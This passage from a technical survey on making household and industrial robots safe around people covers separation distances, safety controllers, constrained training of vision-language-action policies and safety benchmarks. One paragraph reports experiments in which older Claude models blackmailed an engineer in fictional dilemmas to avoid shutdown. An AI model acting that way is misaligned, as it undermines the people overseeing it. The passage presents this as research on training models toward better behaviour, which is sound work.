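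Factories get that separation from simple sensors. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a laser scanner stops the robot when anything enters the protected zone. The scanner doesn't have to recognise people, so an unusual posture or skin tone can't cause the errors it causes in a camera-based detector. The group used its camera only to suggest changes to the zone, which a safety engineer then reviewed, so a camera error could waste time but couldn't make the cell less safe. The companies agreed to host the camera only because it was kept out of the safety system.

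A household robot can't stop for everything nearby, but it could use such a sensor to limit its speed, moving fast only when nothing is within the protective separation distance. If something is closer, the robot would have to move slowly and gently, or recognise what it is approaching.

Agility Robotics' *Built for the Real World*, for example, reports that Digit, the company's humanoid robot for warehouses and factories, now carries a safety controller. This dedicated industrial computer can step in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. Digit's safety functions meet Performance Level d, the level associated with the one-in-a-million target, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. Until 2026, however, that wasn't enough for Digit to work among people, and every Digit in the field operated behind physical barriers.

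The fifth version, which Agility unveiled in September 2026, is meant to do without them when it works near people. Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026) reports that the robot uses AI and new sensors to detect people nearby, and stops or sits down if it has to. NVIDIA, which supplies the computing hardware, describes the detection system as Agility's own.

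This is a significant change because a barrier protects people without having to recognise them, and removing it makes safety depend on recognition. A separate safety controller still protects against software crashes and bad decisions by the policy, but it doesn't by itself protect a worker the detector misses, such as one kneeling behind a pallet. Agility accepts that AI used for safety needs measured performance, known limits and monitoring after deployment, and is helping to write a technical specification on the subject. In its account of the new robot, however, it gives no miss rate and doesn't specify whether the safety detector has its own cameras. Those two facts would reveal more about the robot's safety around people than its performance level does.

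A robot in a home probably needs both a filter and a separate stopping system. The filter can use detailed but fallible perception to steer around people, so the robot rarely gets close enough to need an emergency stop. Without the filter, the robot would keep stopping. The separate system is needed to catch the filter's perception errors, and it can be much simpler because it only has to stop the robot.

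### Robots that can't simply stop

Cutting the power is a reasonable last resort for an arm bolted to a table. But a two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so cutting it can make the heavy robot fall on the person the shutdown was meant to protect. Agility learned this from an earlier version of Digit, whose safety controller was outside the robot. If the controller and the robot lost communication, the robot fell over.

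Digit now makes a category 1 stop, in which the system cuts power to the motors only after the robot has come to rest in a controlled way. This lets the robot stop without falling, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. The new Digit can also sit down, which serves a similar purpose because a seated robot has a much shorter distance to fall.

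A gentler stop takes longer, which increases the separation distance the formula requires. If the robot in the earlier example needed one second to stop from 0.5 m/s, it would travel 25 centimetres while braking, and the protective separation distance would grow from 0.97 to 2.26 metres. The formula also assumes that a stopped robot stays where it is. If there is a real chance that a robot 1.7 metres tall will topple, people need to stay at least 1.7 metres away, even when the robot is standing still. Heavy factory arms have a milder version of the problem, because braking hard can strain the drive or the load.

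Agility is helping to write ISO 25785-1, the industrial standard for robots that must actively balance. Until there is an equivalent for homes, designers can borrow the principle behind Thumm and colleagues' check, that a robot should never begin a movement unless it already has a safe way to finish it. For an arm, finishing safely means coming to rest before contact. A humanoid would have to confirm before each step that it could still reach a stable stance, or sit, without touching anyone.

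## Training the priority into the policy

Training the policy to avoid dangerous movements leaves less for a safety filter to correct. It can also shape choices that a filter handles badly, such as which way to turn a knife before handing it over.

### What safe demonstrations leave out

A demonstration records what an operator did but not what they were avoiding. If an operator carries a mug around a seated person instead of over their lap, the recording fits a rule about people and a habit of turning left at the table equally well. Behaviour cloning trains the policy to copy the path whichever explanation is correct. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out that a policy trained by imitation has no representation of an action's consequences and no mechanism for declining to act.

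*SafeDojo* (2026) studied robot arms working among obstacles. Its starting policy was a version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on collision-free demonstrations. In simulation, the policy completed 52% of its tasks but only 39% without touching an obstacle, so a quarter of its successes included a collision.

A robot can learn more from safe demonstrations if they are compared with what the operator could have done instead. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025) randomly simulates alternative movements and keeps those that would have been more efficient than the recorded one. It assumes the operator passed these up because they broke a rule, and it searches for a rule that forbids them while allowing everything the operator did. This inference depends on the operator always taking the best permitted path. An operator who took a longer route because of a poor camera view would teach the robot a rule that doesn't exist.

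Training on examples of bad behaviour is more direct. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) adds recordings of risky behaviour and trains a network to predict which actions made them risky. It uses multiple-instance learning, which requires labels only for whether a recording contains something risky, not for when it happened. Nobody can ethically collect recordings of robots injuring people, so the bad examples would have to come from simulation, dummies or near misses. Song and colleagues' recordings of operators pulling back are a useful compromise, because they show both the danger approaching and the right response.

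### Recognising a person without acting on it

A policy may already have the information it needs about people without using it to plan. *Act on What You See* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined OmniVLA, a VLA model that steers mobile robots. The study used an image generator to replace pedestrians in robot-camera footage of outdoor pavements with bins, traffic cones, hydrants and similar objects in the same places. Using the model's internal activations, a simple classifier could distinguish the two versions, and another could predict an approaching collision with about 74% accuracy. Yet the model planned much the same path around a person as around a bin.

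The size of the model's detour around a pedestrian depended mainly on visual contrast. Making the same pedestrian stand out more from the background led the model to give them more room. Someone in a grey coat on a grey pavement would therefore get less room than someone in a red coat.

To make the model use what it had encoded, Wang and colleagues connected an intermediate layer, where the distinction was clearest, to the part of the network that outputs movements. They then trained it on 26,663 matched pairs with this penalty:

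$$\max\{0,\;m-(c_{\text{person}}-c_{\text{object}})\}$$

Here $c_{\text{person}}$ and $c_{\text{object}}$ are the clearances the model leaves in the two versions of a scene, and $m$ is 15 centimetres. The penalty is zero once the person gets at least 15 centimetres more clearance than the object. Another term penalises the model for changing its path when only the pedestrian's clothing, pose, age or gender changes, which suits a protected category that includes everyone.

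Of these training methods, this one comes closest to the proposal. It raised the model's accuracy at distinguishing people from objects in its behaviour from 53% to 93%. But the extra room the model gave a person rose only from 0.2 to 4.5 centimetres, less than a third of the target, which shows that a model can favour people in almost every pair but by too little to matter.

This training alone did not make the robot safer. The group counted near-collisions, which it defined as frames where the planned path came within 60 centimetres of anything. Training on the pairs raised the count from 2,460 to 2,580 out of 4,902 frames. A second stage then taught the model to slow down, steer away or stop when the recording showed danger within the next second, and near-collisions fell to 334.

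That improvement is weak evidence that the model prioritizes people, because the count includes obstacles of every kind. In one variant, the second stage reduced the model's accuracy at distinguishing people from objects to 41%, yet near-collisions still fell to 326. Later training can evidently erase the distinction without the loss showing up in an overall safety score, so a developer would need to retest for it after every update.

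The reported 76% increase in "real-world pedestrian clearance" may not be specific to pedestrians, because it matches the rise in average distance from all obstacles in the recorded footage, from 79 to 138 centimetres. In live trials with a pedestrian, the original model collided once in five attempts and the retrained model never did, but there were too few trials to compare the two.

### SafeVLA and the safety budget

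Reinforcement learning offers another way to teach avoidance, because the policy tries actions and training scores the results. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, were among the first to apply it to the safety of VLA models. They used constrained training, which seeks the highest task reward while keeping a measured safety cost within a budget:

$$\max_\theta J_r(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_c(\theta)\le b$$

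$J_r$ is the expected total reward in an episode, $J_c$ the expected total cost and $b$ the budget. In practice, training maximises $J_r-\lambda J_c$, where the multiplier $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. After each round, it changes according to

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha\,(J_c-b)\}$$

with $\alpha$ controlling the size of the step. If the policy exceeds its budget, $\lambda$ rises and unsafe behaviour becomes more expensive. If the policy is under budget, $\lambda$ falls and reward counts for more. The developer therefore chooses an acceptable amount of harm instead of guessing the right penalty.

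The robot worked in simulated homes drawn from a collection of 150,000, where it had to find objects, pick them up or do both. The simulator gave a penalty of one for each violation in five categories, none of which concerned people: getting stuck or colliding in tight corners, hitting something that had gone out of view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a lit stove.

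The comparison was with FLaRe, which starts from the same kind of imitation-trained model and uses reinforcement learning for task success alone.

| Task | Success, FLaRe | Success, SafeVLA | Cost per episode, FLaRe | Cost per episode, SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% | 86.5% | 12.36 | 1.85 |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% | 92.8% | 7.08 | 0.37 |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% | 63.7% | 43.36 | 8.08 |

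Total cost fell by 83.58%, while success rose by about three percentage points on average. Subtracting a fixed penalty from FLaRe's reward worked less well: in the search task, it left a cost of 4.76 and reduced success to 75%. SafeVLA also stayed relatively safe when it failed. In scenes designed to make success almost impossible, it had an average cost of 2.20, compared with 71.68 for FLaRe.

The dangers had to be present during training. When Zhang and colleagues trained the policy in single rooms without the hazardous features, its cost in the search task was 5.01, nearly three times as high as when it trained with them. A policy trained in empty homes would probably be no better prepared for people, whatever penalty its developers set for hitting them.

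### What a budget permits

SafeVLA did much better than training for reward alone, but its limits on safety violations were loose. It set each limit at 20% of FLaRe's violation rate, which allowed about 2.3 violations per episode in the search task. That might be tolerable for bumping into doors, but not for hitting people.

A much tighter budget still permits harm. Suppose a developer allows 0.01 collisions with a person per episode. A policy that hits someone in one episode in a hundred meets the budget exactly, so the multiplier stops rising. At that rate, a household robot that did 50 jobs a day would hit someone every two days on average. Hu and colleagues, who built the AEGIS filter, object more generally that reinforcement learning treats safety as a soft objective and has no way to enforce a boundary while the robot is moving.

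Averaging over episodes can hide something worse. If $p$ is the share of training episodes with a person present, and nobody can be hit in the rest, then

$$J_c=p\times\mathbb E[\text{collisions}\mid\text{person present}]$$

If people appear in 1% of episodes, a policy that hits someone once in each of those episodes still meets a budget of 0.01 collisions per episode. Applying the budget only to episodes with people in them would correct this. The objective as written also discounts later collisions by a factor of 0.99 per step, so a collision at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a collision.

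A budget of zero wouldn't solve the problem. Because the cost can't be negative, $\lambda$ could never fall, and every accidental touch during training would raise it. Eventually the reward would hardly count, and the policy could do best by staying still. A tiny budget has a different weakness. If it allows one collision per million episodes and training lasts 50,000 episodes, a policy that collides at ten times the permitted rate would average half a collision during training. More often than not, training would record no collisions and so apply no correction.

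Pooling different harms under one budget creates another risk, because a rare, serious harm can increase while common, minor ones fall. SafeVLA adds up its five costs and uses a single multiplier for the total. In a breakdown of one test, the total fell from 12.01 under FLaRe to 1.77 under SafeVLA, but the cost of touching dangerous equipment rose from 0.020 to 0.065. Those last two numbers are very small, and the rise may be due to chance. Harm to people should still have its own budget and multiplier, which the mathematics already allows. It also needs a limit that no reward can override, which an average can't provide.

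### Asking whether a safe way out exists

Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, replace the running total of harm with a question about each situation: can the robot still avoid a violation from here? They borrow the idea from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a branch of control theory. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin that is positive when situation $s$ is safe and negative when it breaks a rule. The value of a situation is the worst margin the robot will meet if it behaves as safely as possible from then on:

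$$V(s)=\max_\pi\,\min_{t\ge0}\,\gamma^t\,\ell(s_t)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one. If $V$ is negative, every course of action ends in a violation. An arm that needs 7.5 centimetres to stop can still avoid hitting someone's hand when it is ten centimetres away, but not when it is five centimetres away, even though it hasn't touched anyone yet. A cost that counts only contact is the same at both distances.

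A network called a critic estimates this value for each proposed action, and its estimate $Q$ determines what the policy learns from that moment. With $\delta$ as a small safety buffer, the training loss is

$$\mathcal L=\begin{cases}\mathcal L_{\text{reward}} & \text{if } Q>\delta\\[2pt]\beta\,\mathcal L_{\text{safety}} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The policy learns only to do the task when a safe continuation exists, and only to recover when none does. Reward doesn't count in dangerous situations, so it can't offset the danger, which is close to the ranking a protected category calls for. However, the switch between these two objectives operates only during training. The finished policy runs without the critic, so nothing forces it to recover if it has learned badly.

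The critic needs a safety margin for every camera image. Tayal and Nambi get one by asking a VLM a set of narrow questions, such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. They combine the answers and calibrate them against one label per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. A developer could easily specify the priority by rewriting those questions to ask about people.

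The answers would have to be much more reliable, though. On images of a wheeled robot taken before contact and near the safety boundary, the best version ranked an unsafe image as more dangerous than a safe one only 61% of the time (chance would be 50%). The VLMs in the collision-grounding tests also struggled to recognise when contact was coming.

ShieldVLA did better than SafeVLA in all five simulated tests. An episode counts as a success in these tests only if it has no violations, so the success rates are lower than in SafeVLA's own study.

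| Test | Safety cost, SafeVLA | Safety cost, ShieldVLA | Success, SafeVLA | Success, ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a simple car | 2.66 | 1.30 | 22% | 32% |
| Driving a wheeled robot | 14.6 | 6.90 | 34% | 54% |
| Navigating a home | 1.82 | 1.44 | 59% | 68% |
| Fetching an object | 8.98 | 5.50 | 34% | 49% |
| Reaching past a cylinder | 13.4 | 3.50 | 34% | 45% |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cut in safety cost of 57%, but the figures in the table give 47% if each test counts equally and 55% if the costs are added together first. The improvement is substantial either way, and a further experiment suggests that the switch itself contributed to it. When they kept the same critic on the wheeled robot but used it as an ordinary penalty, success fell from 54% to 33% and cost rose from 6.90 to 7.80.

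None of the testing involved people or a physical robot. The obstacles were circles, cylinders and the furnishings of simulated homes. Considerable safety violations also remained. The wheeled robot spent an average of 6.9 steps per episode, each a tenth of a second, inside the forbidden zone around its obstacle.

People would also expose a weakness in how the critic learns. It updates its estimates towards

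$$(1-\gamma)\,\ell(s)+\gamma\min\Big\{\ell(s),\;\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big]\Big\}$$

The minimum takes the worst value over time, but the expectation $\mathbb E_{s'}$ averages over possible next states. Suppose a person beside the robot has a 90% chance of staying still, which has a value of +1, and a 10% chance of leaning into its path, which has a value of −1. The average is 0.8, so the critic rates the situation as safe despite a 10% chance of collision. This matters little when the obstacle is a cylinder, but for people the critic should use something closer to the worst plausible movement, as Thumm and colleagues do with their spheres.

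The critic also can't learn the safety boundary in situations the policy never encounters during training. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that this is a problem when unsafe events are rare, and a well-behaved robot should rarely come close to hurting someone.

### Practising in imagined video

Reinforcement learning depends on mistakes, but a robot can't be allowed to make them around real people. *SafeDojo* therefore trains the policy inside a world model, a network that takes a camera image and a proposed action chunk and generates video of what would happen next. The policy proposes 16 attempts at a task. One network scores the generated frames for progress, and another estimates the chance of contact at each step. Training then favours attempts that make more progress than the others with less contact, using a multiplier like SafeVLA's. The safety cost uses only the 16 riskiest steps, so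 that a brief dangerous moment isn't averaged out over a long movement.

The method still needs examples of collisions, but these come from simulation. For each set of tasks, the developers trained the world model and safety network on 1,500 simulated recordings, half of them with collisions. For the physical robot, they added 50 collision-free demonstrations of each task.

In simulated tests with an obstacle near the target, SafeDojo completed 53% of tasks without a collision, compared with 45% for SafeVLA and 39% for the starting policy. With obstacles farther along the arm's path, a layout that none of the policies had trained on, SafeDojo and SafeVLA both scored about 50%. On a real arm, SafeDojo averaged 70% over five tasks, although the number of trials was modest.

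In the same comparison, adding the AEGIS filter to the starting policy reduced collision-free success from 39% to 28.5%, mostly because the robot finished fewer tasks. Hu and colleagues had found that AEGIS raised overall success with π0.5, so a filter's value seems to depend on how well the policy recovers when the filter changes its actions.

Practice in a world model would be most valuable around people, since nobody could be hurt, but it would also be hardest to get right there. The model would have to predict whether a person flinches, steps back or fails to notice the arm, and developers could never check its predicted injuries against real ones. SafeDojo's safety network has learned only whether the arm touches an obstacle, so it can't distinguish a brush against someone's sleeve from a blow to the head.

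### One cost for people, or one for every hazard

SafeVLA, ShieldVLA and SafeDojo all depend on someone specifying in advance what counts as unsafe. A home contains too many dangers to list, so training should ideally teach the policy to be careful even around dangers nobody specified.

Zhang and colleagues looked for such an effect by asking GPT-4 to find new types of unsafe behaviour in the robot's recordings. GPT-4 suggested five, including mishandling electrical appliances and getting stuck in doorways. SafeVLA had never been trained on these types by name, but its total cost for them was 0.53, against 11.14 for FLaRe. However, the original five categories already covered 95% to 100% of the same violations, so the result mostly shows that SafeVLA avoided mistakes it had already been trained to avoid.

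Researchers have also tried to learn safety boundaries from data. *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026) learns a safety cost from unlabelled observations, without a hand-written rule. *To Do or Not to Do* (2026) uses demonstrations to map where a policy can rely on its vision, and adds a controller that brings the robot back if it leaves that region. This second approach needs no list of hazards, but its safe region is specific to one goal. It also may not suit a kitchen with people in it, because moving targets remain an unsolved problem and the controller can be too cautious in tight spaces.

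A more direct approach is to define the cost on the person instead of the hazard. It could have three parts, for contact the person hasn't agreed to, excessive force and lost separation:

$$c_t=w_1U_t+w_2\max\Big\{0,\frac{F_t}{F_{\max}}-1\Big\}+w_3\max\Big\{0,1-\frac{d_t}{S_p}\Big\}$$

Here, $U_t$ is 1 during unwanted contact and 0 otherwise, $F_t$ is the force on the person, $F_{\max}$ is the force limit for the part of the body being touched, $d_t$ is the distance between robot and person, and $S_p$ is the protective separation distance. The weights $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set the importance of each term. During agreed contact, the first and third terms would switch off, so that a robot washing someone's arm is penalized only for pressing too hard.

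The distance term would teach the robot to slow down near people as well as keep away from them. If someone is half a metre away and the robot moves at 0.5 m/s, it needs 0.97 metres of separation under the earlier example, so the term is $1-0.5/0.97\approx0.48$. If it slows almost to a halt, it needs only 0.36 metres and the term falls to zero.

Such a penalty also has an advantage over any rule that relies on a detector, because a simulator records where the person is even when the robot's cameras can't see them. The policy would be penalised for pressing on a child under a blanket whether or not it had recognised the child, so it could learn to be gentle with any lump in a bed. All three training methods could use this penalty, but none of them did.

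| Event | SafeVLA's five hazards | Cost on the person |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper bumps someone's forearm | No category | Counted |
| The gripper squeezes fingers while taking a mug | No category | Counted, more as force rises |
| The robot knocks over glasses near its target | Counted | Missed unless someone is hit |
| The robot touches a lit stove | Counted | Missed |
| Hot tea spills from a cup onto someone's lap | No category | Missed |
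| The robot parks in the only doorway during a fire | No category | Missed |

The last two rows show the main weakness of a cost function based on contact, force and distance. The robot may be far from the person when the tea lands on them, and the tea exerts almost no force. A robot blocking the doorway may not be touching anyone. Some gaps are easy to close. If the cost function treats anything the robot carries, pushes or knocks over as part of the robot, it covers a knife in the gripper and a bookcase that topples onto someone. Heat, fumes, electricity and blocked exits would still need their own terms.

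The better design therefore gives the cost on the person its own budget and adds a short list of ways a robot can hurt someone without force. That list should stay much shorter than a list of dangerous objects, because it names types of injury. A kettle, a radiator and a dish straight from the oven would all come under heat.

### Teaching the reason as well as the rule

Research on language models provides some evidence that explanations help training carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments on older versions of Anthropic's Claude, which sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training a model on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in very similar dilemmas reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained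 the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

Another kind of training used examples in which a user faced the dilemma and the model gave advice. About three million tokens (words or parts of words) of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens of dilemmas like those in the test. The advice-trained model also did better on a separate, broader audit of its behaviour. By contrast, Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test could improve the test score without reducing misbehaviour elsewhere.

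The experiments don't fully isolate the effect of reasons. The most important step in preparing the advice was having Claude rewrite each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Rewriting may have improved the answers in ways other than their reasoning, and the group says it doesn't fully understand why several of its methods work. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), a related study, supports the general idea. In it, two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended principles they had been trained on beforehand.

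Nobody appears to have published a comparable experiment on a robot policy. A developer could explain that the robot should wait because a hand is under the lid, and hope that it would also wait when a child's fingers are in a drawer. But a request affects π0.5's movements only through the subtask, so reasons might improve the choice between "close the drawer" and "wait" without changing how the arm moves. OmniVLA's failure to act on what it had encoded about pedestrians also suggests that a model's understanding may not affect its movements.

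For a fair test, researchers could train three versions of a policy on the same demonstrations with people present. One would get plain subtask labels, another labels with reasons, and the third equally long labels with irrelevant text instead of reasons. Researchers could then compare the versions in situations absent from the training data, such as the drawer. If reasons help, the second version should stop more often for fingers but no more often for spoons.

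### Adjusting a finished policy

Developers may not need to retrain a whole model to change how a robot moves. In *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, Tcheng and Zhu (2026) froze a seven-billion-parameter version of OpenVLA-OFT and trained an add-on with 8 to 384 parameters to make a simulated arm carry objects higher while still completing its tasks.

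With 256 parameters, the arm carried a bowl at least 12 centimetres higher on the two tasks it had practised and succeeded 92% of the time. On a task it hadn't practised, it carried the bowl about seven centimetres higher and succeeded 80% of the time. Simply adding the word "high" to the instruction raised the bowl by about two millimetres.

The change cut the robot's success rate across the eight tasks outside its training from 96% to 24%. Another training method did less damage. At full strength, it raised the bowl by 6.5 centimetres on the practised tasks and left success on the other eight at 54%. When Tcheng and Zhu multiplied every number in the add-on by 0.6, the bowl still rose by 3.2 centimetres and success on the other eight recovered to 93%.

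A similar add-on might increase the distance a robot keeps from people, and a household with a frail relative could turn it up. The experiment doesn't show that this would work, since it involved no people and changed a single habit that applied to every object. Distance from people has to depend on where they are, and the robot must still come close to hand someone a mug. Developers would also have to check how each setting affects the robot's other skills. An add-on that makes the arm clumsy could cause more contact than the extra distance prevents, as SmolVLA's collisions in HARP-Bench suggest.

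## Testing the priority without a list of hazards

A developer has to check after every retraining that the robot still puts people first. Most published safety tests check how a model deals with each danger on a list, such as a lit stove or a knife. A good score on such a test is weak evidence of how a robot will move around a person.

### What hazard lists measure

*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) introduced ASIMOV-2.0, a benchmark of physical dangers based on injury reports from American emergency departments. In 319 written scenarios, a model must identify the most likely injury, rate its severity and determine whether a proposed action would help. In 287 short generated videos, it must pick the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury. The benchmark also uses 164 images to test whether the model stays within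 limits such as the heaviest load the robot can lift.

The three largest models tested in 2025 identified the most likely injury correctly 92.3% of the time on average, but the best scores for judging an action's effect were about 74%. On the videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answer was within half a second of the human answer 56% of the time, and a person walking towards a robot covers 80 centimetres in half a second.

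*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues) tests whether VLMs plan household jobs safely. Its 161 simulated scenarios contain 388 risks, and the model completes each job by choosing from 18 ready-made skills. The scoring checks the order of events, so a robot fails if it puts an apple on a dirty plate and wipes the plate afterwards. GPT-4o finished 81.3% of its jobs but only 33.8% safely. When the prompt spelled out the safety conditions, it met 91.2% of those that came up, which suggests that its main weakness was noticing the danger.

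HomeSafe-Bench, which Pu, Sun and colleagues (2026) built from 438 household video clips, tests VLMs as monitors that raise an alarm when a robot is about to do something dangerous. Claude Opus 4.1 raised an alarm in 93.6% of clips, but in 66.9% of clips the alarm came before the danger had begun. Every clip contains a hazard, so a program that always raised an alarm would have a perfect detection rate. The timing scores would reveal this, but the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor would interrupt a robot that was doing nothing wrong, because it has no safe clips.

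None of these tests runs a VLA model. They measure whether a model can answer questions, plan or keep watch, and a robot could do all three well while its arm still dragged someone's sleeve towards the sink. OmniVLA, for example, encoded the difference between a pedestrian and a bin but steered around both in much the same way. The tests also largely leave out people who move and act unpredictably. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulator models only the changes the robot causes, not what the people in the house are doing. A developer can also train a model to pass a test based on any fixed list of hazards.

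*HazardArena* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026; not the *CHIP* group) does test VLA models, using paired safe and unsafe versions of the same movement, such as handing a baby a toy or a knife. The researchers trained four models on the safe versions only. As the models got better at the safe tasks, they also completed more of the unsafe ones, and the same problem appeared on a real robot arm.

This result shows that a robot can appear safe in testing only because it is clumsy, as when it drops the knife on the way to the baby. Chen and colleagues therefore also record whether the robot came within ten centimetres of the relevant object and whether it reached a point where the harm was nearly irreversible. Tests with people need similar intermediate measures, because a gripper that stops a centimetre from someone's eye has only narrowly avoided contact.

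### Conditions that must hold at every moment

The alternative to a list is to state a few properties that must always hold and then look for situations that break them. Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) show how to write such properties in *SafeVLA-Bench*, which despite its name comes from a different group than SafeVLA. They use signal temporal logic, a notation for statements about how measurements change over time. One of their conditions limits contact force:

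$$\mathbf G_{[0,T]}\; f(t)<200\text{ N}$$

Here $f(t)$ is the largest contact force at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the run, and $\mathbf G$ means that the statement holds at every moment. The formula also yields a margin, called its robustness:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\,\big(200-f(t)\big)$$

A run that peaks at 201 newtons has a margin of −1, and one that peaks at 500 has a margin of −300. Both break the condition, but the margin distinguishes a slight excess from a violent blow. Conditions can also apply only at certain times, such as a condition that an object must not tilt by more than 15 degrees while the robot is carrying it.

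The benchmark has eight kinds of condition, covering contact forces, nudged objects, tilting, slipping grasps and strain on the robot. Software selects the conditions that suit each task, so a robot isn't penalised for tilting a bottle to slide it into a wine rack. Fan and colleagues applied the conditions to 24 policies on existing simulated tasks, without changing the tasks or retraining the policies. The table shows some of the results.

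| Policy and setting | Task success | All runs that broke a condition | Successful runs that broke a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter, tabletop | 97.6% | 18.0% | 17% |
| π0.5, tabletop | 96.6% | 22.4% | 22% |
| π0, kitchen | 32.4% | 55.9% | 38% |
| π0.5, kitchen | 42.3% | 48.8% | 47% |
| GR00T-N1.5, kitchen | 47.2% | 59.3% | 56% |
| Xiaomi-Robotics-1, kitchen | 81.9% | 49.9% | 46% |

Each of the 15 tabletop policies with success rates above 90% broke a condition in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen, Xiaomi-Robotics-1 succeeded almost twice as often as π0.5 but broke a condition about as often. Most excessive forces lasted a moment (typically a single control step in the tabletop tasks), so a check of the final scene would miss them.

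Some of these violations may come from the tasks or the conditions. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to a counter, every successful run by every policy broke a condition. The task may be impossible to do without contact, or the limit may be too strict.

The scenes contained no people, and the limits would need to change before they could protect anyone. The 200-newton ceiling is nearly six times the 35 newtons that the assistive-care benchmark allowed on a forearm. Fan and colleagues leave conditions on distance from people to future work, but the notation can already express one. If $d$ is the distance between robot and person, $S_p$ the protective separation distance and $v$ the robot's speed, a basic rule is

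$$\mathbf G_{[0,T]}\big[\,d(t)<S_p(t)\;\Rightarrow\;v(t)\le v_{\text{slow}}\,\big]$$

Whenever someone is too close, the robot must be moving slowly. To put metres and metres per second on one scale, the margin can divide each by its limit:

$$\rho=\min_{0\le t\le T}\;\max\left\{\frac{d(t)}{S_p(t)}-1,\;\;1-\frac{v(t)}{v_{\text{slow}}}\right\}$$

Suppose $v_{\text{slow}}$ is 0.25 m/s. A robot moving at 0.5 m/s, 0.5 metres from someone when the required distance is 0.97 metres, has a margin of −0.48 and breaks the rule. Slowing to 0.2 m/s would raise its margin to at least +0.2. A second rule could allow contact only with the person's agreement and within the force limit. A third could require the robot to let go within half a second of the person pulling away.

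These rules don't mention stoves, knives or plates. Like a training penalty defined in terms of the person, they apply even if the robot hasn't recognised anyone, provided that a simulator or motion-tracking system supplies the person's true position.

### Comparing two runs that differ in one way

Testing whether a robot treats people differently from objects takes two runs that are identical except for one change, because fixed limits can't show the difference. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. They use it when they can't specify the right output for a single run but know how the outputs of two runs should relate.

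In *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots*, Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026) applied the method to five VLA models, using 9,320 pairs of simulated runs. Between the runs in each pair, they changed the wording, the lighting, the target's position or the objects nearby, then measured how far apart the robot's two paths were. Adding an object the robot had no reason to touch broke the expected relation most often. The scenes contained no people, but the result suggests that a person in the background could also disturb a robot's movements.

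The number of problems found depends heavily on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 10 centimetres between paths, the paired tests found 3,527 problems that an ordinary check of task success had missed, compared with 882 at 30 centimetres. Valle and colleagues based these tolerances partly on the spread of their early results. For people, the tolerance should be based on how much room a person needs. Testers should also repeat each unchanged scene, because a policy that starts from random numbers can take a different path each time.

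Three paired tests would cover most of what the protected category requires.

One test has the robot do the same task twice, first in an empty room and then with a person standing in it. The second time, the robot must not move faster near the person's position, or come closer to it, than it did when the room was empty. A robot that ignores people will move the same way both times and pass, so the test catches only robots that behave less safely when a person is present.

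**Replacing an object with a person.** A box stands beside the robot's path in one run, and a person of the same size in the other. The robot must be more cautious with the person:

$$d_{\text{person}}\ge\min\{d_{\text{object}}+m,\;S_p\}$$

Each $d$ is the shortest distance between the moving robot and the person or box, and $m$ is the extra room a person should get. If $m$ is 15 centimetres and the robot passes the box at 10 centimetres, it must pass the person at 25 or more. The $S_p$ term caps this requirement, so a robot that already keeps a safe distance from everything doesn't have to give people even more room. OmniVLA would fail wherever the cap didn't apply, because even after special training it gave people only 4.5 centimetres more room than objects on average.

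Another test varies the person's clothing, age, skin tone and posture while keeping their position the same. No version of the person should get less protection than the standard one, but more is acceptable, as when the robot gives a toddler extra room. Because a crouching body has a different shape, testers should measure distance from its nearest surface. Detectors miss children much more often than adults, so failures seem most likely when age is varied.

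Pairing also makes small differences easier to find. Suppose testers run 200 scenes with an adult and the same 200 with a child. The robot comes too close to both in 10 scenes, to only the child in 14 and to only the adult in 4. It therefore fails in 12% of the child scenes and 7% of the adult scenes. If testers treat these as separate samples, a gap this large would happen by chance about 9% of the time. A paired analysis uses only the 18 scenes with different outcomes, and a split of 14 to 4 or wider would happen by chance only about 3% of the time.

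The three tests catch different robots:

| Robot | Adding a person | Object replaced by a person | Changing the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores people | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Moves erratically when people are in view | Fails | May fail | May fail |
| Gives extra room only to standing adults | Passes | Passes with a standing adult | Fails |
| Gives everyone extra room | Passes | Passes | Passes |
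| Never moves | Passes | Passes | Passes |

A pair of matched scenes is informative only if the change could have affected the robot. *LIBERO-MAX* (2026) compares matched scenes in which something changes partway through a task, and it separately reports how often the change happened and the policy received a new image afterwards. Without that figure, a trial in which a person walked in after the arm had finished would count as a pass.

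### Searching for the case that breaks a rule

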